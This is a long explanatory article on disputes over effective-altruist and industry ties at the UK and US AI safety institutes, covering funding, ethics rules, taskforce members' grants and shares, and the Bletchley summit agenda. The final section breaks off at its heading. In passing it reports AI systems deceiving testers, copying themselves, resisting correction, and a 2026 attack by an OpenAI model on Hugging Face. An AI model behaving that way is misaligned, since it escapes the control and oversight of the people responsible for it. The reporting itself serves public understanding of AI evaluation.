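# Effective-altruist ties and staffing disputes at the US and UK AI safety institutes

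## Effective altruism, the two institutes and the idea of capture

The UK and US governments each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023. These small public bodies test the most capable AI models and study the harm those models could do, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Both have since changed names, and both have faced the complaint that people with ties to effective altruism had too much influence over their hiring and research. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing a catastrophe caused by AI.

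In Britain the complaint dates from 2023, when critics directed it at the taskforce that became the institute and at the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. In the United States it became public in March 2024, when VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher with links to EA. The report cited at least two anonymous sources.

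### How part of effective altruism came to worry about AI

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford in 2012. Much of the movement's early work concerned global poverty. Its members asked which charity saves the most lives for a given sum, how much of a salary to give away, and which career does the most good. Effective altruists compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how few people already work on it, and how much extra effort would help. An enormous, neglected problem can rank high by this method even when nobody is sure how to solve it.

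Longtermism, which MacAskill did much to popularise, is the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a leading moral priority. Its supporters reason that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect whether and how well they live. This makes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, look like the most important problem. If a thousand trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, an action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives on average, more than any vaccine or bed net programme could save.

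AI became a concern of the movement through the work of Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described how a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended. The worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. If such a system resisted correction, people might lose the ability to direct or stop it, which specialists call loss of control. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten, against about one in a thousand for nuclear war. Very few researchers worked on the problem at the time, so by the movement's own method it was an obvious cause to fund.

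One can reject longtermism and still accept the conclusion. For anyone who thinks AI has even a few percent chance of killing most people within decades, protecting people already alive is reason enough to act. Some scientists came to this worry through machine learning, and the best-known example at the UK institute is Yoshua Bengio, who sits on its advisory board. Believing that AI could be catastrophic is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that someone belongs to EA.

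Critics object to the reasoning as well as to its influence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that the probabilities used in these calculations are expert opinions, unsupported by the kind of repeated trials that establish the odds of a coin toss. They also object that counting a huge future population makes any present concern, including a violation of human rights, negligible by comparison. They define longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should *dominate* decisions, which is close to what MacAskill calls strong longtermism and goes well beyond his basic claim that the future is one key priority among others. Their second objection is most forceful against strong longtermism. The first also applies to Ord's one in ten estimate, and it recurs in another form in the dispute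 at NIST.

### Who pays for the work

The largest funder linked to EA is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set it up with Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky. It had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, and it funds global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare as well as AI. Müller and Spielkamp put its spending on AI safety research at $336 million, citing a 2023 tally on the web forum LessWrong.

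For most of 2022 the field had a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and effective altruism's most famous donor, launched it that February to spend heavily on longtermist causes, including AI. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy and gave EA a bad reputation that coloured later coverage. VentureBeat's report on Christiano introduced the movement by mentioning "FTX founder and jailbird Sam Bankman-Fried" and repeated the opinion that it had become "cult-like".

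The same money also funds some of the journalism about the institutes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a sympathetic account of the US body in 2026, includes a disclosure that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder.

### NIST and the trouble with hypothetical risks

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, maintains reference standards and develops methods that laboratories and manufacturers use to check their instruments. It lists its core competencies as measurement science, "rigorous traceability" and the development and use of standards. Traceability means that a reading can be linked to a common reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations. NIST does not regulate companies. They mostly adopt its guidance, including its cybersecurity guidelines and its January 2023 AI risk framework, because customers expect it or contracts require it.

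A measurement needs a defined quantity, something to compare it with, and trials that another laboratory can repeat, and a catastrophe that has never happened offers none of these. Laboratories can test whether a model has abilities that might lead to one, such as deceiving its testers or copying itself to another computer. The score on such a test is a measurement, but estimating the chance of a disaster from it requires judgement, and measurement scientists have professional reasons to distrust that step whoever proposes it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and that he understood why its scientists were apprehensive about "an evaluation program for hypothetical risks". He still considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the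 tasks that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given NIST, such as work on chemical and biological threats.

So unease at NIST could have come from dislike of a movement or dislike of a method, and the anonymous accounts are not enough to separate the two cleanly. UK ministers showed a similar discomfort in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), where they conceded that some AI risks were "contentious and polarising" and promised to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the empirical.

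The current US mandate, on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the body to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The risks that count as demonstrable change as the technology does. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte used the phrase "loss of control" to describe an attack that one of OpenAI's models had just made on the AI company Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

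### Where the two bodies sit

The UK institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no equivalent of NIST above it. Ministers created it by making a temporary taskforce permanent. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the responsible minister to a House of Lords committee, dates the prime minister's announcement to 26 October 2023, a week before the government published the institute's scope. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The institute has no power to regulate and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

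The British institute had no long-standing scientific staff who might object, so the dispute there came mainly from outside academics, campaigners and journalists. In the US, the newcomers joined an agency with more than a century of established practices, and the reported revolt came from their colleagues.

| Name | Dates | Parent department | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | April to November 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology | £100m initial investment |
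| UK: AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 | Science, Innovation and Technology | Taskforce's 2024–25 funding, continued yearly |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Since February 2025 | Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 |
| US: AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Commerce, within NIST | $10m a year from fiscal 2024 |
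| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Commerce, within NIST | $10m in fiscal 2026, plus a loan |
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | Commerce, within NIST | $10m a year |

The yearly UK figure comes from the AI Security Institute's account of itself, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is the source for the new £120 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American, because it adds to the American budget half of a $10 million loan that the US centre is drawing over two years. It also reports that the UK institute has more than three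 times the staff, though both bodies are small enough that one senior appointment can matter a great deal.

The "super intelligence" in the newest American name comes from President Trump's September 2026 order that agencies use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", and is unrelated to Bostrom's use of it. Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI. The department in the table's last row also needs a qualification, since the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

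### Four kinds of tie

People who say that an official is "linked to EA" or "too close to the labs" may mean any of four things, and conflict-of-interest rules treat them very differently.

The clearest case is a financial interest in an AI company, such as shares, options or a stake in a fund that owns them. US criminal law forbids federal employees from taking part in a matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they sell the asset or obtain a waiver or exemption. British civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department, which decides how to manage them.

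The rules on past employment at a company are less strict. Under US ethics rules, for one year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party, unless the agency authorises the work. Shares kept from the old job fall under the stricter financial rule. Governments often treat past work at an AI company as a qualification. The AI Security Institute advertises that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and that its research leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people outside the companies have worked on the largest models, so governments have little choice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

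Grants from an EA funder are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy has typically funded a non-profit research group, which has paid the person who later joins the government. The one-year rule would cover the research group if it sought a contract from the agency, but would not normally cover the foundation. The foundation also doesn't sell a product that the agency might test. Rules on outside pay apply to people already in federal jobs, though secondment schemes allow universities and some non-profits to lend staff. In 2023 the UK government thanked companies and civil society organisations for offering to second people to its institute.

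The rules almost entirely exclude shared beliefs and friendships. The US regulation on impartiality does not require employees to stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. It does cover household members, close relatives and any organisation in which the employee actively participates, so it could apply to someone who runs an EA group but not to someone who merely agrees with one. Officials judge for themselves how a friendship would look to a reasonable outsider.

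The complaint about EA ties mostly concerns grants and beliefs. A department can therefore truthfully say that an appointee has met every ethics requirement without addressing what the critics dislike. But a bar on officials with strong views about AI risk would also exclude people who are sure the risk is negligible.

### Capture by an industry, capture by a network

A public body is captured when it is steered towards the interests or outlook of a narrow outside group. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, when he argued that industries seek out regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A company gains a lot from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses only a little, so the company has more reason to lobby. Later writers added a softer version, cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does because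 they share schools, careers and social circles with people in it.

Neither institute writes binding rules, but an outside group could still influence which risks the staff test, whom the institute hires, who receives its grants and what it publishes. Industry capture would show up in choices that save companies money or embarrassment, such as lenient tests or withheld reports. A philanthropic network has no product to protect, and its members generally believe they are serving the public. It would influence an institute through the supply of experts. For example, a foundation could fund fellowships and research posts for a decade, and when a government suddenly needed experts, most of those available would share the foundation's priorities.

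Müller and Spielkamp come closest to making this case. They describe a "general encroachment" of EA ideas, personnel and money into politics, and their main example is an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The example shows a route for influence but is weak evidence of an effect, because Heinrich had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019 and was a natural choice for the role. Showing capture would require some idea of what the public body would have done otherwise, a departure from that in the direction the outside group wanted, and a reason to think the group caused the departure.

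The two forms can also overlap. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into the AI developer Anthropic in 2022. Müller and Spielkamp argue that a focus on extinction suits the companies, because it draws attention from present harms and threatens no current business model. Some demands from people worried about extinction fit this argument badly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the same paper lists among the influential organisations, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, which would have immediately cost the leading companies money.

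## The UK taskforce of 2023 and its members' ties

The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and by October journalists were accusing it of being too close to both technology companies and effective altruists. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted a unit that could study the risks of these systems quickly, so they modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team under an outside chair that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines.

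The taskforce's outside chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary. According to the government's June notice of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted an article in which he had predicted that voters and politicians would probably ignore AI's risks until somebody misused the technology with disastrous results.

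Hogarth found about 1,500 civil servants in the department and one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. By 7 September, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) claimed in its first progress report to have a research team with more than 50 years of combined experience. Five days later, Hogarth told a House of Lords committee that the team had ten people and that the private sector was offering such people ten times as much pay, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Anyone recruiting from so small a pool would meet candidates whom AI companies or EA funders had paid.

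### Advisers, researchers and partners

The progress report named seven members of an external advisory board. Three held government posts in intelligence or national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capital investor. Another member was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who had led two of the main medical bodies. She told the University of Birmingham, where she is a professor, that she was "relieved" to see health and care included.

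The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in them. He was also Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research. The remaining two members were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, before co-founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

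Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, who leads a group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge, worked with the taskforce while it planned its research before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described his role as consultative. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, directed the civil servants. The department told reporters that it had chosen the board members after "robust due diligence" (McGrath, 2023, *Turing Prize laureate and GCHQ boss join Sunak’s AI taskforce*).

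The first outside organisations to sign up to work with the taskforce included ARC Evals, the arm of Christiano's ARC that tests whether models can act and copy themselves without human help, along with Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the think tank RAND and the security company Trail of Bits. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, lent its two co-founders to develop tests of social effects. In October the taskforce signed contracts with the companies Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, according to the government notice reproduced in SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). By its second progress report, on 30 October, the taskforce had eleven partners (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It had also recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms who had led the machine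 learning ethics team at Twitter.

When peers questioned Hogarth in September, they criticised the board's narrow membership rather than any EA ties. Baroness Harding pointed out that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and said he seemed to be building a single-discipline team. Hogarth replied that he was eleven weeks into the job, would add members, and had put national security first because the possible harm there was large and the warnings were urgent. He called it "a sequencing challenge". The government had meanwhile let the AI Council, an older panel of outside experts, lapse. In a parliamentary answer, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the junior minister Scully (2023) said the council members' terms had finished and promised a wider group of advisers to broaden the range of opinion.

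### Krueger's grants

The accusation about EA came from The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy, data and disinformation. In an October 2023 dossier, it called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and said the taskforce included several adherents of effective altruism. Byline Times published a shorter version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Together, the two texts made claims about Krueger, Christiano, Clifford and Bengio. Most of the claims that can be checked against grant records or government notices are accurate, but some of the descriptions are not.

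The Citizens listed five grants for Krueger, which add up to $2.34 million. Open Philanthropy made two of them, worth $1 million and $250,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million.

"Personally" is wrong for at least part of the money. Open Philanthropy made the $250,000 grant to the University of Cambridge, over four years, to support Krueger's machine learning research. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 round set aside up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at his laboratory. Grants like these benefit a professor a good deal, including by enlarging his group and advancing his career, but they are not personal income. The figures for the other three, worth $1.89 million, are The Citizens' own.

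The list also omitted a $140,050 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers, for its collaboration with Krueger. The Citizens further reported that he had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity, and had helped to arrange a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Mila, where he had studied under Bengio.

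Nearly all of this evidence concerns EA funding, one of the four kinds of tie. Funders linked to EA paid for a large part of Krueger's research. That funding gives him no stake in a company that the taskforce might test, and it is indirect evidence of his beliefs. Among the people The Citizens examined, his work had the most EA funding and his role was one of the most temporary.

### Christiano, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

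Byline Times reported that Paul Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. The foundation had disclosed these ties when it published the grant. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) also states that Dario Amodei, another OpenAI researcher, advised the foundation and lived in the same house, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the deal.

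The advisory role matters more than the shared house, which has attracted most of the attention. The foundation said it thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", two of whom worked for OpenAI. The record does not show what either man advised about this grant, and OpenAI was then a non-profit, so neither held shares that the money could have made more valuable. Still, a public body would want an adviser in that position to step aside, though a foundation spending a private donor's money had no obligation to require it.

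All of this happened six years before the taskforce existed. Three more recent matters bear on it more directly.

- Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, according to The Citizens, and OpenAI had turned itself into a "capped-profit" company in 2019. Staff who stayed on after that date could have had a financial interest in its success. Byline Times asked the department whether Christiano still had one and received no answer. Of all the questions about him, this is the one that a conflict-of-interest rule most plainly covers.
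- His own organisation was a partner of the body he advised. The progress report confirms this, and The Citizens added that Karnofsky now advised ARC and that EA-affiliated bodies had funded it heavily. The report gives no sum for the ARC Evals work. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported, in rather garbled wording, that board members were serving as individuals and under some restriction on procurement.
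- Byline Times reported that he was a director of Ought, a non-profit AI research group that received $5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022. This claim is absent from The Citizens' longer dossier. It describes a grant to an organisation that he helped to oversee, with no suggestion that he received the money, and the fund had collapsed before the taskforce began. The article also quoted a columnist's view that recipients should return FTX money, which is a criticism of Ought's ethics and has little bearing on advice to a British minister.

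Christiano's beliefs are easier to establish than Krueger's. The Citizens described him as vocal in his support for effective altruism, both on its platforms and on his own blogs. He had an EA tie in the ordinary sense, as well as a tie to a company whose models the taskforce expected to examine.

### Clifford's investors and Bengio's sponsors

According to The Citizens, Entrepreneur First raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who had also invested in 2017. The two men therefore stood to profit if Clifford's firm did well, but The Citizens found nothing that would make Clifford richer if DeepMind did well. The Citizens did not pursue the more useful question of whether any start-up in the firm's portfolio was selling AI products or safety tools to the government.

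Clifford had taken a sabbatical from the firm for his government work. The week after the summit he told a House of Commons committee that he would leave that Friday and go "back to private sector life". His case shows why the rules on what officials may do after they leave matter for a body that brings people in for a few months.

Bengio's case resembles Krueger's, except that the money came from a company rather than a foundation. By The Citizens' count, Google gave the Mila institute $10 million: $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and $1.5 million in 2022. Bengio had thanked Google for its support on the company's blog. The dossier also includes a more personal tie, which Byline Times left out. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow bought in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio,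 and he stayed on as a research adviser. ServiceNow sells software to the NHS and several British departments, but it was not one of the companies that had promised the taskforce access to their models.

Both texts cite the $2.4 million that Open Philanthropy gave to Mila, Bengio's institute, as evidence about Krueger. If Google's grants to Mila count as a tie of Bengio's, so does this one, but The Citizens never drew that conclusion.

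### Hogarth's shares and the department's rules

Hogarth, the chair, had the most direct financial interests in AI companies, though The Citizens had no finding of its own about him. Baroness Stowell, who led the Lords committee, asked him in September how his conflicts were being managed. He replied that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, and was selling what fell within the taskforce's scope. He called doing this for an unpaid job "definite lunacy, in some ways". Stowell suggested that the department publish the arrangements to protect him, and he said he would welcome that.

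The department declined. Munby (2023) wrote to Stowell on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement, that it was commercially sensitive, and that they "are putting in place" measures for each of his holdings. Hogarth had been in the job for four months by then, and the present tense suggests the measures were still incomplete.

The names came out much later. The department first published its registers of interests in October 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), and added Hogarth's entry a few days afterwards. An updated version, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope:

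- Anthropic, which builds the Claude models
- Conjecture, an AI safety company
- Lakera, which sells security tools for AI
- Stability AI, best known for its image generator

He sold the first three at their value on the date he became chair, so he earned nothing from any later rise, and he arranged to receive no gain from the Stability AI shares. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to share what he learned in the job with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural but withdrew from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

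These terms are strict and cost Hogarth money, but because the department did not publish the list of companies in 2023, outsiders could not check how it was managing the relationships with Faculty and Stability AI. Hogarth sold a fifth holding, in Faculty, which the department had judged to be outside the taskforce's scope. Faculty was one of three companies that won a taskforce contract in October 2023. The register does not date the sale, so it is unclear whether he still owned the shares then. If he did, the recusal rule would have applied. At the Lords hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI gave evidence beside Hogarth and welcomed his appointment, before the department had named the companies.

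The government's notice of 18 October 2023 announcing the Faculty contract said only that Hogarth and the department had a duty to identify any "actual, potential or perceived" interests that might conflict with his public role. For everyone else, the department relied on a sentence in the first progress report promising that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and that the standard business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs people take after leaving government, would apply when their terms ended.

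The British code for board members of public bodies requires appointees to declare financial and non-financial interests, including those of close family. The form that the department published for Hogarth has headings for voluntary roles and previous employment, and Christiano's seat at Ought and his time at OpenAI would fit under them. But nobody outside the department could see how it had applied the policy to its advisers in 2023. Byline Times asked what the policy meant in practice and got no reply. It was therefore unclear whether any adviser still held shares or options in an AI company, how the taskforce separated Christiano's advice from its work with ARC, and whether the department counted grants from an EA funder as an interest.

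### Counting the ties

Counting members' ties can partly test the charge that EA adherents ran the taskforce. The table covers the chair, the seven advisers and the five researchers named in the two progress reports, but not civil service managers or the staff of partner organisations. An EA tie means work for an EA funder or organisation, or a grant from one for the person's research or institute. An industry tie means shares in an AI company, present or past work for a technology company or an investor in such companies, or company money for the person's institute. "None found" means that neither the government's pages nor The Citizens' investigation documents such a tie.

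| Person | Role | EA tie | Industry tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | None found | Shares in five AI companies; partner at Plural |
| Matt Clifford | Board vice-chair | None found | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First |
| Yoshua Bengio | Board | Open Philanthropy grant to Mila | Google grants to Mila; ServiceNow adviser |
| Paul Christiano | Board | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | Worked at OpenAI |
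| Alex van Someren | Board | None found | Former venture capital investor |
| Matt Collins | Board | None found | None found |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Board | None found | None found |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Board | None found | None found |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | None found | None found |
| David Krueger | Researcher, consultative | Grants to his research | None found |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher | None found | None found |
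| Jade Leung | Researcher | None found | Worked at OpenAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Researcher | None found | Worked at Twitter |

Three of the thirteen had an EA tie, seven had an industry tie and five had neither. Bengio and Christiano had both. The EA count depends slightly on how a tie is defined. It falls to two without Bengio, whose only link is a grant to a large institute, and rises to four with Leung, who, before joining OpenAI, worked at a governance centre inside Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

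The chair, director and research director had no documented EA ties. Christiano sat on an external board with six other people, and Krueger advised for a few months. The public evidence therefore does not support the claim that EA adherents ran the taskforce. It gives more support to The Citizens' complaint about industry links, since more than half the people named had them, although van Someren's and Chowdhury's are slight.

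But the table includes both people who could judge claims about machine learning and people who had other roles. Seven of the thirteen were AI specialists, including all three with EA ties. Security officials and a family doctor would naturally have relied on the specialists in discussions of what a future model might do. That reliance is a channel of influence, and it fits the idea of a network that works by supplying experts.

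Most of the researchers are also missing from the count because the government never named them. The first progress report described recruits with experience at Microsoft and DeepMind, and at three non-profits that Open Philanthropy had funded: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The report did not give the number of recruits from each organisation, which would be better evidence of EA's influence in the taskforce than information about Christiano's housemates.

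People who worried about extinction did not think the government had adopted their priorities. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, by a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, called it "a shame" that neither the taskforce nor the summit addressed existential risk. The taskforce's first progress report does not use the word "existential", and its main examples of risk are cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Convergence Analysis researcher also strongly disagreed with a POLITICO article of September 2023, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which argued that effective altruists were pushing British policy in the wrong direction. By then the debate had moved from the government's appointments to the subjects it had chosen for the Bletchley summit.

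## Criticism of the Bletchley summit's agenda and what Parliament concluded

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Trade unions and rights groups complained that the government was worrying about distant catastrophes when AI was already harming people, and that it had invited the companies that build AI while leaving out most of the people AI affects. The agenda seemed to reflect effective altruists' fear of human extinction, so people who suspected the movement of steering British policy could cite it as evidence. A Commons committee questioned the organisers within a week, and a Lords committee published its own conclusions three months later.

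### What the summit covered and who went

The government restricted the summit to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Officials said existing talks on AI at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI mostly dealt with other questions or took place among rich countries, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain wanted a narrower subject and a wider range of countries. Twenty-eight countries took part, and several, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, belonged to none of those three groups.

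Delegates discussed four kinds of risk:

- misuse, mainly by criminals and terrorists, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons
- unexpected abilities in new models
- loss of control over advanced systems
- harm from the spread of AI through society, such as bias, job losses, disinformation and the concentration of wealth in a few companies

Only the last of these dealt mainly with harms that were already familiar.

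The summit's guest list was different on the second day. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, explained the arrangement to MPs the following week, as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The first day was meant to be "broad and inclusive". On the second, Rishi Sunak chaired a meeting between like-minded governments and nine AI developers, while the technology secretary chaired another for ministers from all 28 countries. Seven of the nine developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Elon Musk's AI company and, because it releases its models openly, the French start-up Mistral.

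Civil society had a small place on the first day. The government's published list of participants included the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mostly on present harms, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which work on catastrophic ones. *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, described the civil-society guests as "very few". Frank reported that most of the civil-society organisations in town met at the British Library instead because they were not on the list.

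### The letter to Sunak

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Connected by Data's Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, listed Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, AI Now and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. Some people associated with the government's disbanded AI Council also signed.

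The signatories called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They would instead have discussed problems such as workers fired by an algorithm, applicants unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and artists and small firms squeezed out by a handful of large companies. They wrote that dealing with current problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

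Some of these complaints were about the British government's conduct. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale. ARTICLE 19 called on the government to halt and roll back mass surveillance systems. Because the summit focused on future models built mostly by American companies, ministers could talk about the dangers of AI without defending these practices.

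The summit's agenda and its guest list were separate matters, but the signatories linked them by pointing out that the risky frontier systems were built "by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". In the passages that the organisers released to the press, the signatories blame companies and do not mention effective altruism. The unions objected to the power of business, and the fear of extinction mattered to them because it seemed to serve that power.

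### The organisers' defence

Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, appeared before the Commons committee on 8 November. Greg Clark, its chair, asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system counted as a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford said. He rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Because nobody could predict what those models would be able to do, he thought the risks described as long-term might be only a year away.

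He also gave an example of a present harm that the summit had covered. Researchers from the new institute opened each roundtable with a demonstration, including one on bias and social harm. In it, a model gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the person asking was working class. Mian told MPs that much of the taskforce's early work had not yet been peer reviewed, so the demonstration is weaker evidence of how models behave than of what delegates saw.

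Mian thought press coverage had "massively oversold" the split between civil-society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction. He said the groups that attended did not divide so neatly, and that the companies did a lot of work on bias.

But Clifford conceded that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and said participants still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. The critics were therefore right about the emphasis, even if the organisers had not excluded present harms.

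Clifford responded to the charge that large companies had captured the process by arguing that the summit had placed burdens on them that small firms did not face. He said seven very large corporations were having to open their models to safety testing, while no small business was. But he also told the committee that the testing agreement was non-binding and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". The government had not asked for the models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, because it thought it could do the tests without them.

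Clark's strongest questions were about what the government was doing outside the summit. He read from draft American guidance that would require federal agencies to report on their use of AI in policing, immigration decisions and tenant screening. The British equivalent, a standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms, was voluntary and had produced six reports in over a year. Clark also asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes disrupting an election. Mian did not know, and said the department would consider the question in its response to the consultation on its White Paper. The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the King's Speech the day before the hearing did not include one.

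These gaps are real, but concern about extinction is unlikely to have caused them. The government had already decided to rely on existing regulators in its March 2023 White Paper, more than two months before Sunak announced the summit, and the transparency standard was even older. Ministers wanted light regulation for most uses of AI, whatever they thought about loss of control. At most, the critics can say that a well-publicised summit gave ministers an answer to the charge that they were doing nothing about AI.

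### What people at the summit reported

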